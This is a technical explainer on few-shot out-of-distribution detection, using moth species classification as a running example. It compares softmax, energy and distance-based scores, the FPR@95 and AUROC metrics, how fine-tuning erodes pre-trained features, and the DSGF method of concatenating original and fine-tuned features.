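# Few-shot out-of-distribution detection with combined pre-trained and fine-tuned features

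## What is few-shot out-of-distribution detection, and how is it measured?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside the classes, or the kind of data, a classifier was built for. Inputs that do belong are in-distribution (ID). The few-shot version allows only a handful of labelled training examples per class. Each example is a "shot", so a 2-shot classifier of 100 species has learned from 200 labelled photographs. In *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this setting and counted anything up to 16 shots as few.

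A classifier for 100 species of moth may receive a field photograph of a species that is not among the 100. An ordinary classifier cannot return "none of these". It divides a total probability of one among the 100 species and outputs the most probable. The output doesn't show that this is a mistake, and its probability can be high. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. Dong and colleagues are concerned with a more serious mistake, in which an invasive species is labelled as a native one when it should have raised an alert.

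### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector has the same two parts. A scoring function $S$ turns each input $x$ into one number, and a threshold $\lambda$ divides the numbers:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \quad \text{otherwise flag it as OOD.}$$

A higher score here means a more familiar input. Dong and colleagues use the opposite sign, so a high score means uncertainty. The difference is only a convention, but it can confuse anyone comparing formulas. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual practice of setting $\lambda$ so that 95% of ID inputs pass. This requires no OOD examples, but it does require enough ID examples to locate the 95% mark, which is hard when there are two per class.

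The detector runs alongside the classifier. The classifier must still correctly name a moth that passes the threshold, so the task also includes ID accuracy, the share of ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

### Features, logits and the ways to train them

A neural network processes an image in layers. The last layer but one outputs a vector of numbers, the features, written $h(x)$ below. The final layer, or classification head, turns the features into one number per class, the logit. For class $c$ it is a weighted sum, $z_c = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c$, where training sets the weights $w_c$ and the offset $b_c$. The softmax function then converts the logits of all $C$ classes into probabilities:

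$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}.$$

Two photographs per species are too few to teach a network general visual features, so few-shot work starts from a pre-trained model, which has already learned them from a large and varied collection of images. Dong and colleagues use a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of layers. It was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which contains about 14 million images.

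The labelled examples then adapt this model to the task, and Dong and colleagues compare four ways to do this. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network as well as the head. This gives the model the most freedom to fit the new classes, but also to fit incidental details of just two photographs. At the other extreme, linear probing trains only a new head on the network's unchanged features.

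Parameter-efficient tuning falls between the two. It freezes the original weights and trains small additions. An adapter is a small extra network inside each transformer layer, whose output is added to the layer's existing signal rather than replacing it. Prompt tokens are extra trainable vectors that pass through the layers with the image's tokens and influence how the network processes them. Dong and colleagues insert ten per layer, and prompts of this kind make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Adapters and prompt tokens both change the network's final features, even though the original weights stay frozen. Dong and colleagues' method, DSGF (Domain-Specific and General knowledge Fusion), therefore joins the fine-tuned features to the original ones.

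### Scores computed from the logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c.$$

A model usually gives its top class a lower probability on an OOD input than on an ID input, even when both probabilities look high. The entropy score uses the whole distribution instead of its peak. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, so its negative serves as a familiarity score:

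$$S_{\text{ent}}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c.$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and falls to $-\log C$ when all classes are equally likely. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a closely related score and found that its results closely tracked those of the maximum probability. Dong and colleagues add a third score in this family, the variance of the class probabilities.

All of these inherit a weakness of the softmax, which depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose three species receive logits of 5, 2 and 1 for one photograph, and 2, −1 and −2 for another. The top probability is 0.94 both times, although the network responded much more strongly to the first. The maximum logit keeps that information:

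$$S_{\text{ML}}(x) = \max_c z_c.$$

It gives 5 and 2. The energy score also keeps it, while drawing on every class. Energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and low energy means a familiar input, so the score is the negative energy:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_c}, \qquad S_{\text{en}}(x) = -E(x).$$

For the two photographs it comes to 5.07 and 2.07. (The appendix to Dong and colleagues' paper omits the exponential from the energy formula, which would define a different quantity.) *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave top probabilities of 1.0 to an ID image and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD collections, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID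 inputs, switching from maximum probability to energy cut the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%.

Using the top probability as a score has another fault when classes are closely related, as with similar moth species. If two species look almost identical, a photograph of either may produce logits of 8, 8 and 0. The top probability is then only about 0.5, and the detector may flag a familiar moth as OOD because the probability is split between the two species. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a reason to use the maximum logit instead. On Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit lowered the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted from 53.0% to 36.6%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten well-separated classes, the two scores performed about equally well.

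These comparisons come from models trained on full datasets, and the ranking can change at two shots. When Dong and colleagues fully fine-tuned their model on two images for each of the thousand classes of ImageNet-1k, energy was the worst of their six scores. It missed 89% of OOD inputs, compared with 82% for maximum probability and 75% for entropy. At 16 shots, energy was the best of the six. No score was best throughout. One plausible explanation is that the size of a logit is informative only after training on enough data, though their experiments do not isolate the cause.

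### Scores computed from the features

The remaining two scores skip the logits and measure distance between feature vectors. The cosine nearest-neighbour score takes the similarity between the new input and the most similar training example $x_i$:

$$S_{\text{NN}}(x) = \max_i \frac{h(x)^\top h(x_i)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert \, \lVert h(x_i)\rVert}.$$

The division removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions count. Sun and colleagues instead scale each vector to length one and take the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. For vectors of length one, squared distance equals two minus twice the cosine, so the two versions rank inputs identically when $k=1$. Sun and colleagues use $k=50$ for CIFAR-10, which is sensible with 5,000 training images per class. With two images per moth species, the 50th neighbour must belong to another species, and Dong and colleagues use the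 single nearest neighbour. Since this score needs no classification head, it also works on a pre-trained model without fine-tuning.

The Mahalanobis score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarises each class by its mean feature vector $\mu_c$ and measures how far the input lies from the closest mean:

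$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features vary around their class means, pooled over all classes. Its inverse rescales the distance so that a deviation counts for more in directions where ID examples vary less. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance. Sun and colleagues tested the features of their own network and found that the classes did not follow that distribution. Their nearest-neighbour score, which does not make this assumption, wrongly accepted 29% of OOD inputs on CIFAR-10, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis.

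Having few shots can also make the covariance matrix impossible to invert. With 100 species and two photographs each, the deviations from the class means span at most 100 independent directions, while a common size of vision transformer outputs 768 features. *Igeood*, a 2022 paper on another distance-based detector, notes that the inverse is often missing even in ordinary use, and that a pseudo-inverse takes its place. A pseudo-inverse ignores every direction in which the training examples did not vary, and an unfamiliar moth may differ from the familiar ones in those directions.

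### FPR@95 and AUROC

To test a detector, researchers score a set of ID inputs and a set of OOD inputs not used in training, then measure how well the scores separate the two sets. They mostly use two measures of this separation.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of the ID test inputs pass. Lower is better. Suppose the test has 200 photographs of the taught species and 100 of other species. The threshold is set so that 190 of the 200 pass. If 30 of the other 100 also pass, FPR@95 is 30%.

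AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting half. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. Take three ID moths with familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD moths with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ID–OOD pairs:

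| | OOD 0.7 | OOD 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ID 0.9 | correct | correct |
| ID 0.8 | correct | correct |
| ID 0.6 | wrong | correct |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. FPR@95 on the same five moths is much worse, at 50%. The threshold must pass all three ID moths to pass at least 95% of them, so a single badly scored ID moth sets it at 0.6, where one of the two OOD moths also passes.

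The two measures can rank detectors differently. In *CUBE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested insect classifiers on photographs from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The Extended detector had a better AUROC than MixOE (95.5% against 95.0%) but a worse FPR@95 (22.8% against 17.9%). Their own detector was best on both, at 96.1% and 16.1%, but it still passed about one unknown insect in six as a known species, which is not obvious from the AUROC. None of these detectors was few-shot, and all three also trained on auxiliary species outside the ID classes.

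Some papers write FPR@95 as FPR95, and others as FAR95. But *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) uses FAR95 for the reverse quantity, the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

Neither measure reflects whether accepted inputs are labeled correctly. With two shots per class on Food-101, a collection of 101 dishes, Dong and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model reached an AUROC of 95% when using the energy score to detect non-food inputs, but it labeled only 27% of the dishes correctly.

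### New classes and new styles

The difficulty of the task depends heavily on the type of OOD input. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training but comes from the same kind of data, such as a new moth species photographed with the same camera. Under non-semantic shift, the class may be familiar, but the style, source or background has changed. Many papers call this covariate shift or, for text, background shift. For images, *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs that receives a sketch or cartoon of a class it was trained on. For text, Arora and colleagues give an example of each type: a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers (semantic), and a classifier of film reviews that receives book reviews (non-semantic, since praise reads much the same in both).

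The system has to decline to name the 101st moth, because none of its 100 labels is correct, but it may well label a sketch of a familiar class correctly. Arora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on short film reviews and ran it on reviews of businesses. Accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.4%, so rejecting the business reviews would have thrown away mostly correct answers. Maximum softmax probability barely separated the two sources, with an AUROC of 57.5%, whereas a score based on how well a language model predicts the wording reached 98.7%. On news stories from unseen categories, maximum softmax probability did better, at 78.9% against 60.2%. An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of shift was tested. Many modern detectors responded more to changes of style than to new classes, and much of their apparent progress disappeared on *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a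 dataset of hand-picked new classes with the style of the images held constant.

Many benchmarks mix covariate and semantic shift. Dong and colleagues describe their first group of tests, which show scenes, textures and plants to classifiers of food, pets or everyday objects, as mainly covariate shift. But a photograph of a forest differs from a food classifier's training images in class as well as appearance. Their second setting pairs CIFAR-100 with Tiny-ImageNet, another set of small object photographs. It is closer to pure semantic shift and far harder. With prompt tokens, two shots and the energy score, AUROC was 99% on Food-101 and 77% on CIFAR-100.

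OOD detection is relatively hard for insects because an unknown species often resembles a known one in wing shape and colour. Tan and colleagues used a classifier trained only on ID species and obtained an AUROC of 96.7% for unknown insects that were not moths, 94.7% for unknown species from elsewhere and 92.9% for unknown local species.

### Why labels are scarce, and what the shot count omits

A moth is easy to photograph, but identifying its species reliably requires a specialist. *Insect Identification in the Wild* (2024), which introduced a large collection of insect images, attributes the poor state of insect data partly to the scarcity of human experts. It also describes the data as long-tailed, meaning that a few common species supply most of the pictures and a great many supply very few. A vast number of insects remain undocumented, as the species-discovery benchmark *TerraIncognita*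 (2025) points out, so for some species there is no data to collect yet. Rare diseases pose a similar problem because there are few cases.

The shot count includes only the labelled examples gathered for the task, not the pre-training data. A 2-shot classifier for ImageNet-1k uses 2,000 labelled examples, on top of the 14 million images used in pre-training. Shot counts are therefore not directly comparable between detectors built on different pre-trained models. Other few-shot detectors, including the prompt-learning methods CoOp and LoCoOp, build on CLIP, which was trained on nearly 400 million image-text pairs. Dong and colleagues attributed their slightly weaker detection than LoCoOp at 16 shots to this difference in scale.

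Pre-training also makes it less clear what "never taught" means. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) state the field's convention that the labelled data for the task define what is ID, whatever the pre-training data contained. The thousand classes of ImageNet-1k are also in ImageNet-21k, so a 2-shot experiment on them starts from a model that has already been trained on many images of those classes. The model may also have been trained on images of the OOD classes. Dong and colleagues' plant photographs exclude the classes of ImageNet-1k, but it is unclear how many of the plants are in ImageNet-21k. The 101st moth could be missing from the classifier's labels even though the underlying network was pre-trained on hundreds of pictures of that insect.

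## What does fine-tuning add to a model's features, and what does it remove?

Fine-tuning strengthens features that separate the training classes and can remove others. During pre-training on a large and varied collection, almost any property of an input can be useful: a photograph's background, its lighting, whether it is a photograph at all, or, in text, sentence length and word order. When the model is fine-tuned to classify 100 moth species, only features that distinguish the species are useful. Suppose every training photograph shows a moth on the same white sheet beside a light trap. The sheet doesn't help to identify the species, so the model can stop representing it without making more mistakes on the training data. It may then fail to detect that a new photograph shows a car park. But its features also respond more strongly to wing markings, which should help to detect a 101st species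 on the same sheet.

If this is right, pre-trained features should be better than fine-tuned ones at detecting non-semantic shift and worse at detecting semantic shift. If one set were better at both, there would be little reason to run two models.

### A reversal in text

*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test, using eight pairs of ID and OOD text collections. In four pairs, the shift is mainly non-semantic. These pair short film reviews (SST-2) with long ones (IMDB), and tweets with Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw) for toxic-language detection, with each collection serving once as the ID data. In the other four, the OOD texts belong to classes left out of training, either news topics or kinds of request to a dialogue system. Chen and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base,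 a language model with 110 million parameters, before and after full fine-tuning on the ID data. They applied the Mahalanobis score to both versions, so only the features differed, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

Under non-semantic shift, FPR@95 was 29.9% for the pre-trained features and 81.0% for the fine-tuned ones. Under semantic shift, it was 70.7% and 33.9%. The reversal appeared in every pair:

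| ID data | OOD data | FPR@95, pre-trained | FPR@95, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.01% | 91.3% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Twitter | Jigsaw | 44.4% | 88.5% |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | 73.7% | 96.3% |
| News Category | unseen topics | 90.1% | 58.2% |
| AGNews | unseen topics | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| ROSTD (requests) | unseen requests | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| CLINC150 (requests) | unseen requests | 73.3% | 12.3% |

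Even the better features sometimes missed most OOD inputs. The pre-trained model accepted 74% of tweets as ID when the ID data were Wikipedia comments, and the fine-tuned model accepted more than half of the articles on unseen news topics. The overall pattern does not depend on the Mahalanobis score, since nearest-neighbour distances gave almost the same four averages.

Part of the pre-trained model's weakness on new classes came from how Chen and colleagues extracted its features. Their main experiments used the final vector of the first token. When they instead averaged the vectors of all tokens in the first and last layers, the pre-trained model's FPR@95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% on new classes but rose from 29.9% to 36.0% on non-semantic shift. The fine-tuned model still did better on new classes, but by 14 percentage points instead of 37.

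The choice of pre-trained model also mattered, but mainly before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with BERT, an older language model, and with the larger RoBERTa-large. After fine-tuning, all three models had an FPR@95 of 81–85% on non-semantic shift and 33–35% on new classes. Before fine-tuning, BERT's FPR@95 on non-semantic shift was 61% and RoBERTa-large's was 59%, both about twice that of RoBERTa-base. Chen and colleagues attribute RoBERTa-base's advantage over BERT to more diverse pre-training data, but RoBERTa-large's result suggests that a bigger model does not necessarily have better features for this purpose.

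Uppaal and colleagues found the same reversal, with a more extreme result for texts from other domains. They used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts sorted by topic, as ID data and seven other collections as OOD data. One was RTE, which contains sentence pairs for testing logical inference. With the Mahalanobis score, RoBERTa features without fine-tuning detected every RTE text at the 95% threshold, an FPR@95 of 0%. The best fine-tuned model had an FPR@95 of 24.8%. The model without fine-tuning also reached 0% on five of the other six collections and 1.2% on the sixth, IMDB.

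Uppaal and colleagues describe the shift from 20 Newsgroups to RTE as semantic shift with a change of domain, because the classes differ as well as the kind of text. To remove the change of domain, they split a single collection of news articles into known and unseen categories. Pre-trained features then did barely better than chance, with an FPR@95 of 93.9% and an AUROC of 55%, while fine-tuning with the ordinary classification loss gave 46.7% and 88%. Pre-trained features therefore detect a new class easily only when it also comes in an unfamiliar kind of text.

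Detection across domains is not always near-perfect. When Chen and colleagues used the short reviews of SST-2 as the ID data and drew OOD texts from other tasks, the average FPR@95 was 35.8% with pre-trained features and 48.8% with fine-tuned features. Text length may partly explain why Uppaal and colleagues got better results with 20 Newsgroups as the ID data. Its posts average 289 tokens, while most of their OOD collections consist of very short texts, which a simple word count might have detected well. IMDB is the clear exception, with reviews averaging 230 tokens, and its reviews were the only OOD texts that the pre-trained model ever accepted as ID.

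### Which information disappears

Chen and colleagues used probes to look for the lost information. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's features. If it succeeds, the features must contain information about that property. One of their probes predicted the length of a sentence and the other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, neither of which helps much in judging whether a film review is positive.

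They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and saved copies during training. They then ran both probes on each copy and measured how well it detected IMDB reviews as OOD. As training continued, sentiment accuracy tended to rise, while both probes became less accurate and the AUROC for IMDB fell. Length is an obvious clue for detection, because an SST-2 review averages 19 tokens and an IMDB review 230. But the evidence is only a correlation, since many properties of the features change during training and they did not restore the length information to see whether detection recovered.

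Uppaal and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, the mean vectors of the different newsgroups were only 1.5° apart on average, while a typical post was 4.3° from the mean of its own newsgroup. The classes therefore overlapped in one tight cluster, and texts from another domain fell outside it. After a single epoch (one pass through the training data), the class means were about 91° apart and a typical post was 20° from its own mean, so the classes formed separate clusters. OOD texts from another domain now tended to fall between these clusters, where their distance from the nearest one was less unusual. The same change helped with unseen news categories because it separated ID and OOD texts that had previously overlapped.

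Fine-tuning can keep making out-of-distribution detection worse after accuracy has stopped improving. One epoch of fine-tuning on IMDB gave an accuracy of 93.8% and an FPR@95 of 25.4% on SST-2 reviews. After ten epochs, accuracy was 93.9%, but FPR@95 had risen to 61.8%. Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping for this reason. Even after one epoch, though, detection was much worse than before fine-tuning, when FPR@95 on the same pair of datasets was 0.4%.

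If forgetting causes the failure, fine-tuning that better preserves the original features should reduce it. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to do this. The first, RecAdam, is an optimiser that penalises movement away from the pre-trained weights. The second gives the classification head a learning rate ten times higher than the rest of the network, so that more of the adaptation can happen in the head. The third, LP-FT, trains the head alone before fine-tuning everything. Otherwise, the early errors of a randomly initialised head would cause large and fairly arbitrary changes to the features beneath it.

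| Features | FPR@95, non-semantic shift | FPR@95, semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| RecAdam | 78.4% | 33.1% |
| Faster head | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| LP-FT | 60.3% | 41.6% |

LP-FT recovered about 40% of the lost performance on non-semantic shift, and the other two methods recovered less than 10% each. All three slow or limit the change in the features, but they keep the same classification loss, which does not reward the network for representing sentence length. Features that help separate the classes can still displace features that do not. LP-FT also lost some of the benefit of fine-tuning, as FPR@95 on new classes rose by almost eight points. The faster head slightly improved results on both non-semantic shift and new classes, so improving one does not always worsen the other.

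Changing the loss helped more. Chen and colleagues also tested an existing method that adds a loss term to pull examples of the same class together and push different classes at least a set distance apart. It lowered FPR@95 on non-semantic shift to 51.7%, but results on new classes got about four points worse. Nearly all of the improvement came from the film reviews and Twitter, and the result with Jigsaw as the ID data did not improve.

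Linear probing avoids this loss because it leaves the features unchanged, but it can produce a poor classifier. On 20 Newsgroups, Uppaal and colleagues reached only 61% accuracy after 100 epochs of linear probing, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. Both research groups therefore had one model that classified well and another that was better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of text. Chen and colleagues responded by adding the two models' scores together in a method called GNOME.

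### The domain feature collapse theorem

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) turns the white sheet argument into a theorem. The theorem uses mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$ and is zero when the two are independent. Entropy, $H(a)$, measures the uncertainty in $a$ itself.

The theorem makes four main assumptions:

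- The input $x$ consists of two independent parts, the class features $x_y$ and the domain features $x_d$. In the training data, $x_y$ alone determines the label $y$.
- All training inputs come from a single domain.
- The representation $z$, which the network computes from $x$, is sufficient. It keeps everything in $x$ that bears on the label, so $I(x;y \mid z)=0$.
- Training finds the sufficient representation that minimises the information bottleneck loss, $\mathcal{L}=I(x;z)-\beta I(z;y)$. The first term penalises information kept about the input, and the second rewards information about the label. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

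The conclusion is that $I(x_d;z)=0$, so the representation carries no information about the domain features.

The proof first simplifies the loss. Since $z$ is a function of $x$, $I(x;z)$ equals $H(z)$. Every sufficient representation also has the same value of $I(z;y)$, namely $I(x;y)$. The best sufficient representation is therefore the one with the smallest entropy. Yang and colleagues then compare representations that depend on the class features, the domain features or both. The same result follows more quickly from splitting the entropy in two:

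$$H(z)=I(x_y;z)+I(x_d;z \mid x_y)\;\ge\; I(x;y)+I(x_d;z).$$

The first term on the right is the label information that any sufficient representation must contain. The second is the additional domain information, which cannot overlap with the first because the two kinds of features are independent. A representation containing only the correct label would have an entropy of exactly $I(x;y)$. Any representation with $I(x_d;z)>0$ has higher entropy, so it cannot be the minimum.

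In the moth example, identifying one of 100 equally common species takes 6.64 bits. Suppose the sheet is damp on half the nights, regardless of which moths arrive. A representation that also records whether the sheet is damp takes 7.64 bits, but the extra bit doesn't help identify the species.

### How far the theorem explains real networks

The weakest assumption is full compression, in which the features would contain only the label and all training photographs of one species would in effect share a single code. Ordinary classification training minimises the error on the labels and has no explicit term for the entropy of the features. Yang and colleagues accept that large networks with little regularisation may not reach the minimum. In Uppaal and colleagues' experiment, posts were still about 14° from their class mean after ten epochs. Full compression would also discard any wing detail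 not needed to name the 100 species, and some of that detail could reveal a new one.

The entropy in the theorem also describes only the training data, not the inputs that a detector has to catch. A feature that never varies in the training data has zero entropy, so the theorem rules out recording the damp, which varies, but allows a unit that responds to the white sheet. That unit would give the same output for every training photograph and add nothing to the loss. For constant features, the theorem shows only that preserving them does not reduce the loss. Whether they survive depends on how updates to shared weights happen to affect them. Yang and colleagues appeal to this kind of forgetting when they discuss fine-tuned models, but it is not part of the proof.

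Their experiments cannot confirm the conclusion directly either, because they do not measure mutual information. Yang and colleagues connect it to detection through Fano's inequality, which gives the lowest error rate possible for a given amount of information. If half the inputs come from the familiar domain and half from elsewhere, and $d$ records which, the inequality becomes

$$H_b(e)\ge 1-I(d;z),$$

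where $e$ is the error rate and $H_b(e)$ is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability $e$. With half a bit of information, no detector can get its error rate below about 11%. A low error rate therefore proves that the features contain a good deal of domain information. A high error rate proves much less, because the information may be there while the score makes poor use of it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

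Their results suggest that it often happens. They fine-tuned DINOv2, a pre-trained vision transformer, on image collections that each cover one domain, such as satellite photographs, food or diseased leaves. They held out a third of the classes as new classes from the same domain, and used digits, street numbers, textures, scenes and other unrelated images as out-of-domain inputs. The averages below cover ten collections and exclude an eleventh, of rocks, which Yang and colleagues treated as an outlier because its images were too varied.

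| Features and score | FPR@95, new classes in the same domain | FPR@95, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, nearest neighbour | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned, nearest neighbour | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| Fine-tuned, maximum softmax probability | 65.4% | 43.0% |

The first two rows, which use the same architecture and score, reproduce the reversal from the text experiments. But the fine-tuned features clearly retained some information about the domain. Changing the score from maximum softmax probability to Mahalanobis, with the same network, more than halved FPR@95 on other domains, and the Mahalanobis score detected over 80% of these inputs. Its FPR@95 was 0.3% on slides of colon tissue, which is hard to reconcile with near-total loss of domain information. On food it was 37.3%, compared with 0.6% for the pre-trained features. These results fit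 a partial loss that varies greatly between datasets better than the theorem's result of exactly zero domain information.

The butterfly collection is the closest to the moth example. Using nearest neighbours, the pre-trained model wrongly accepted 93.0% of butterflies from unseen species but none of the images from other domains. Fine-tuning lowered the first figure to 77.6% but raised the second to 48.7%. Yang and colleagues avoid this trade-off with a domain filter, which checks each input against the pre-trained features before it reaches the fine-tuned model's detector.

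### The same comparison with a few labelled images

None of these three studies was few-shot. Chen and colleagues used training sets of 6,920 to 143,614 texts, and even CLINC150, which has 150 classes, had 100 examples per class. Uppaal and colleagues used 11,314 posts from 20 Newsgroups and larger sets for their other tests. One of the smallest datasets in Yang and colleagues' experiments had 2,786 images of 75 butterfly species, or about 37 per species before any were set aside for testing. With two examples per class, fine-tuning might do less damage because there is less to learn, or more because incidental details have more influence.

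Dong and colleagues provide the few-shot evidence, all of it from images. They applied the nearest-neighbour score to their vision transformer without changing its weights, and obtained an AUROC of about 86% with ImageNet-1k as the ID data, 99.7% with Food-101 and 71% with CIFAR-100. The labelled images served only as reference points for measuring distance. The table compares the untouched model with the fully fine-tuned one, using the same score for both:

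| Images per class | ImageNet-1k, untouched / fine-tuned | Food-101, untouched / fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, untouched / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.9% / 76.0% | 99.7% / 96.0% | 71.3% / 61.2% |
| 4 | 87.2% / 83.1% | 99.6% / 97.9% | 74.2% / 68.5% |
| 8 | 86.7% / 86.1% | 99.7% / 98.8% | 76.2% / 74.5% |
| 16 | 86.6% / 87.7% | 99.7% / 99.4% | 78.5% / 76.7% |
| All | 85.4% / 90.4% | 99.3% / 99.2% | 83.7% / 84.2% |

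At two shots, the pre-trained model without fine-tuning was well ahead of the fully fine-tuned model on ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-100, and the gap narrowed as the number of images grew. Full fine-tuning overtook it at 16 shots on ImageNet-1k, only with the full training set on CIFAR-100, and never on Food-101. The pre-trained model also improved on CIFAR-100, from 71.3% to 83.7%, even though its features stayed the same, because more labelled images gave it more reference points.

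At two shots, the advantage over full fine-tuning holds for the energy score as well as for nearest neighbours. On ImageNet-1k, linear probing reached an AUROC of 87.6% with the energy score, compared with 69.1% after full fine-tuning. Adapters and prompt tokens also avoided most of the loss from full fine-tuning. Their two-shot nearest-neighbour AUROC was about 86%, similar to that of the original pre-trained model.

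The CIFAR-100 result differs from the pattern in text. Fine-tuned features were ten points worse at two shots, even though the shift from CIFAR-100 to Tiny-ImageNet is mostly semantic, which should favor them. Two images per class are probably too few to teach the network how a class varies, so fine-tuning disturbs the original features before it forms useful class clusters to replace them.

The pre-training may be just as important. RoBERTa was pre-trained on text without class labels, but image models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k learned from labelled data that includes the Tiny-ImageNet classes. Their features may therefore separate many of the OOD classes even before fine-tuning. A model whose pre-training did not cover the OOD classes, which could happen with rare moths, might have a smaller advantage.

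On these numbers alone, someone with two images per class could use the untouched model as the detector. Combining it with a fine-tuned model is worthwhile only if the weaker model detects some OOD inputs that the stronger one misses. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with four OOD photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife images. The fully fine-tuned model gave low uncertainty scores to two of them, and the untouched model gave low scores to the other two. Neither four chosen examples nor each model's average AUROC can show how often the models' errors differ. A better test is whether detection improves when the two sets of features are joined.

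## How is a detector built on the concatenated features?

DSGF, the method of Dong and colleagues, puts the two feature vectors end to end and trains a new classification layer on the result. The procedure has five steps:

1. Copy the pre-trained model and fine-tune the copy on the labelled ID images, using full fine-tuning, adapters or prompt tokens. Keep the best checkpoint (a saved state of the model from some point in training) and the original model.
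2. Pass every training image through both models. This gives the original features $h_o(x)$ and the fine-tuned features $h_{ft}(x)$, each a vector of $d$ numbers.
3. Concatenate them into one vector of length $2d$: $h_{fs}(x) = [h_o(x);\, h_{ft}(x)]$.
4. Train a new linear layer for 20 epochs to predict the labels from the concatenated vectors. The loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the layer gives to the correct class.
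5. Pass each new image through both models and the new layer, and compute any of the logit scores, such as energy or entropy. Alternatively, apply the nearest-neighbour score to the concatenated vectors, which does not involve the new layer at all.

Both networks stay frozen after the first step. If each training image is always cropped the same way, it needs only one pass through each network, and all 20 epochs can reuse the stored vectors. The new layer also replaces the fine-tuned model's own classification head, so it both classifies the moth and supplies the logits for detection. The way the two vectors are normalised affects how much each model counts.

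The first step excludes linear probing because linear probing leaves the features unchanged, so concatenating them with the original features would give two copies of the same vector.

### A sum of two linear classifiers

The new layer has a weight matrix $W$ with one row per class and $2d$ columns. The first $d$ columns multiply the original features and the rest multiply the fine-tuned ones. Calling these two blocks $W_o$ and $W_{ft}$ gives

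$$z = W\begin{bmatrix} h_o \\ h_{ft}\end{bmatrix} + b = W_o h_o + W_{ft} h_{ft} + b.$$

Each species' logit is therefore the sum of one term from each model and an offset. Setting $W_{ft}$ to zero gives an ordinary linear probe on the original model, and setting $W_o$ to zero gives a linear classifier on the fine-tuned features. The best fit to the training labels is therefore at least as good as with either model alone, though the same may not hold for new photographs.

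Training two linear classifiers separately and adding their logits would give a formula of the same form, but usually with different weights. In joint training, both blocks learn from a single shared error. For one training image with label $y$, the gradients of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_o} = (p - e_y)\,h_o^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ft}} = (p - e_y)\,h_{ft}^\top,$$

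where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the combined logits give the correct species a probability of 0.99. The error is then tiny and neither block changes much, even if one of them would have named the wrong species on its own. Separate training would keep correcting that block.

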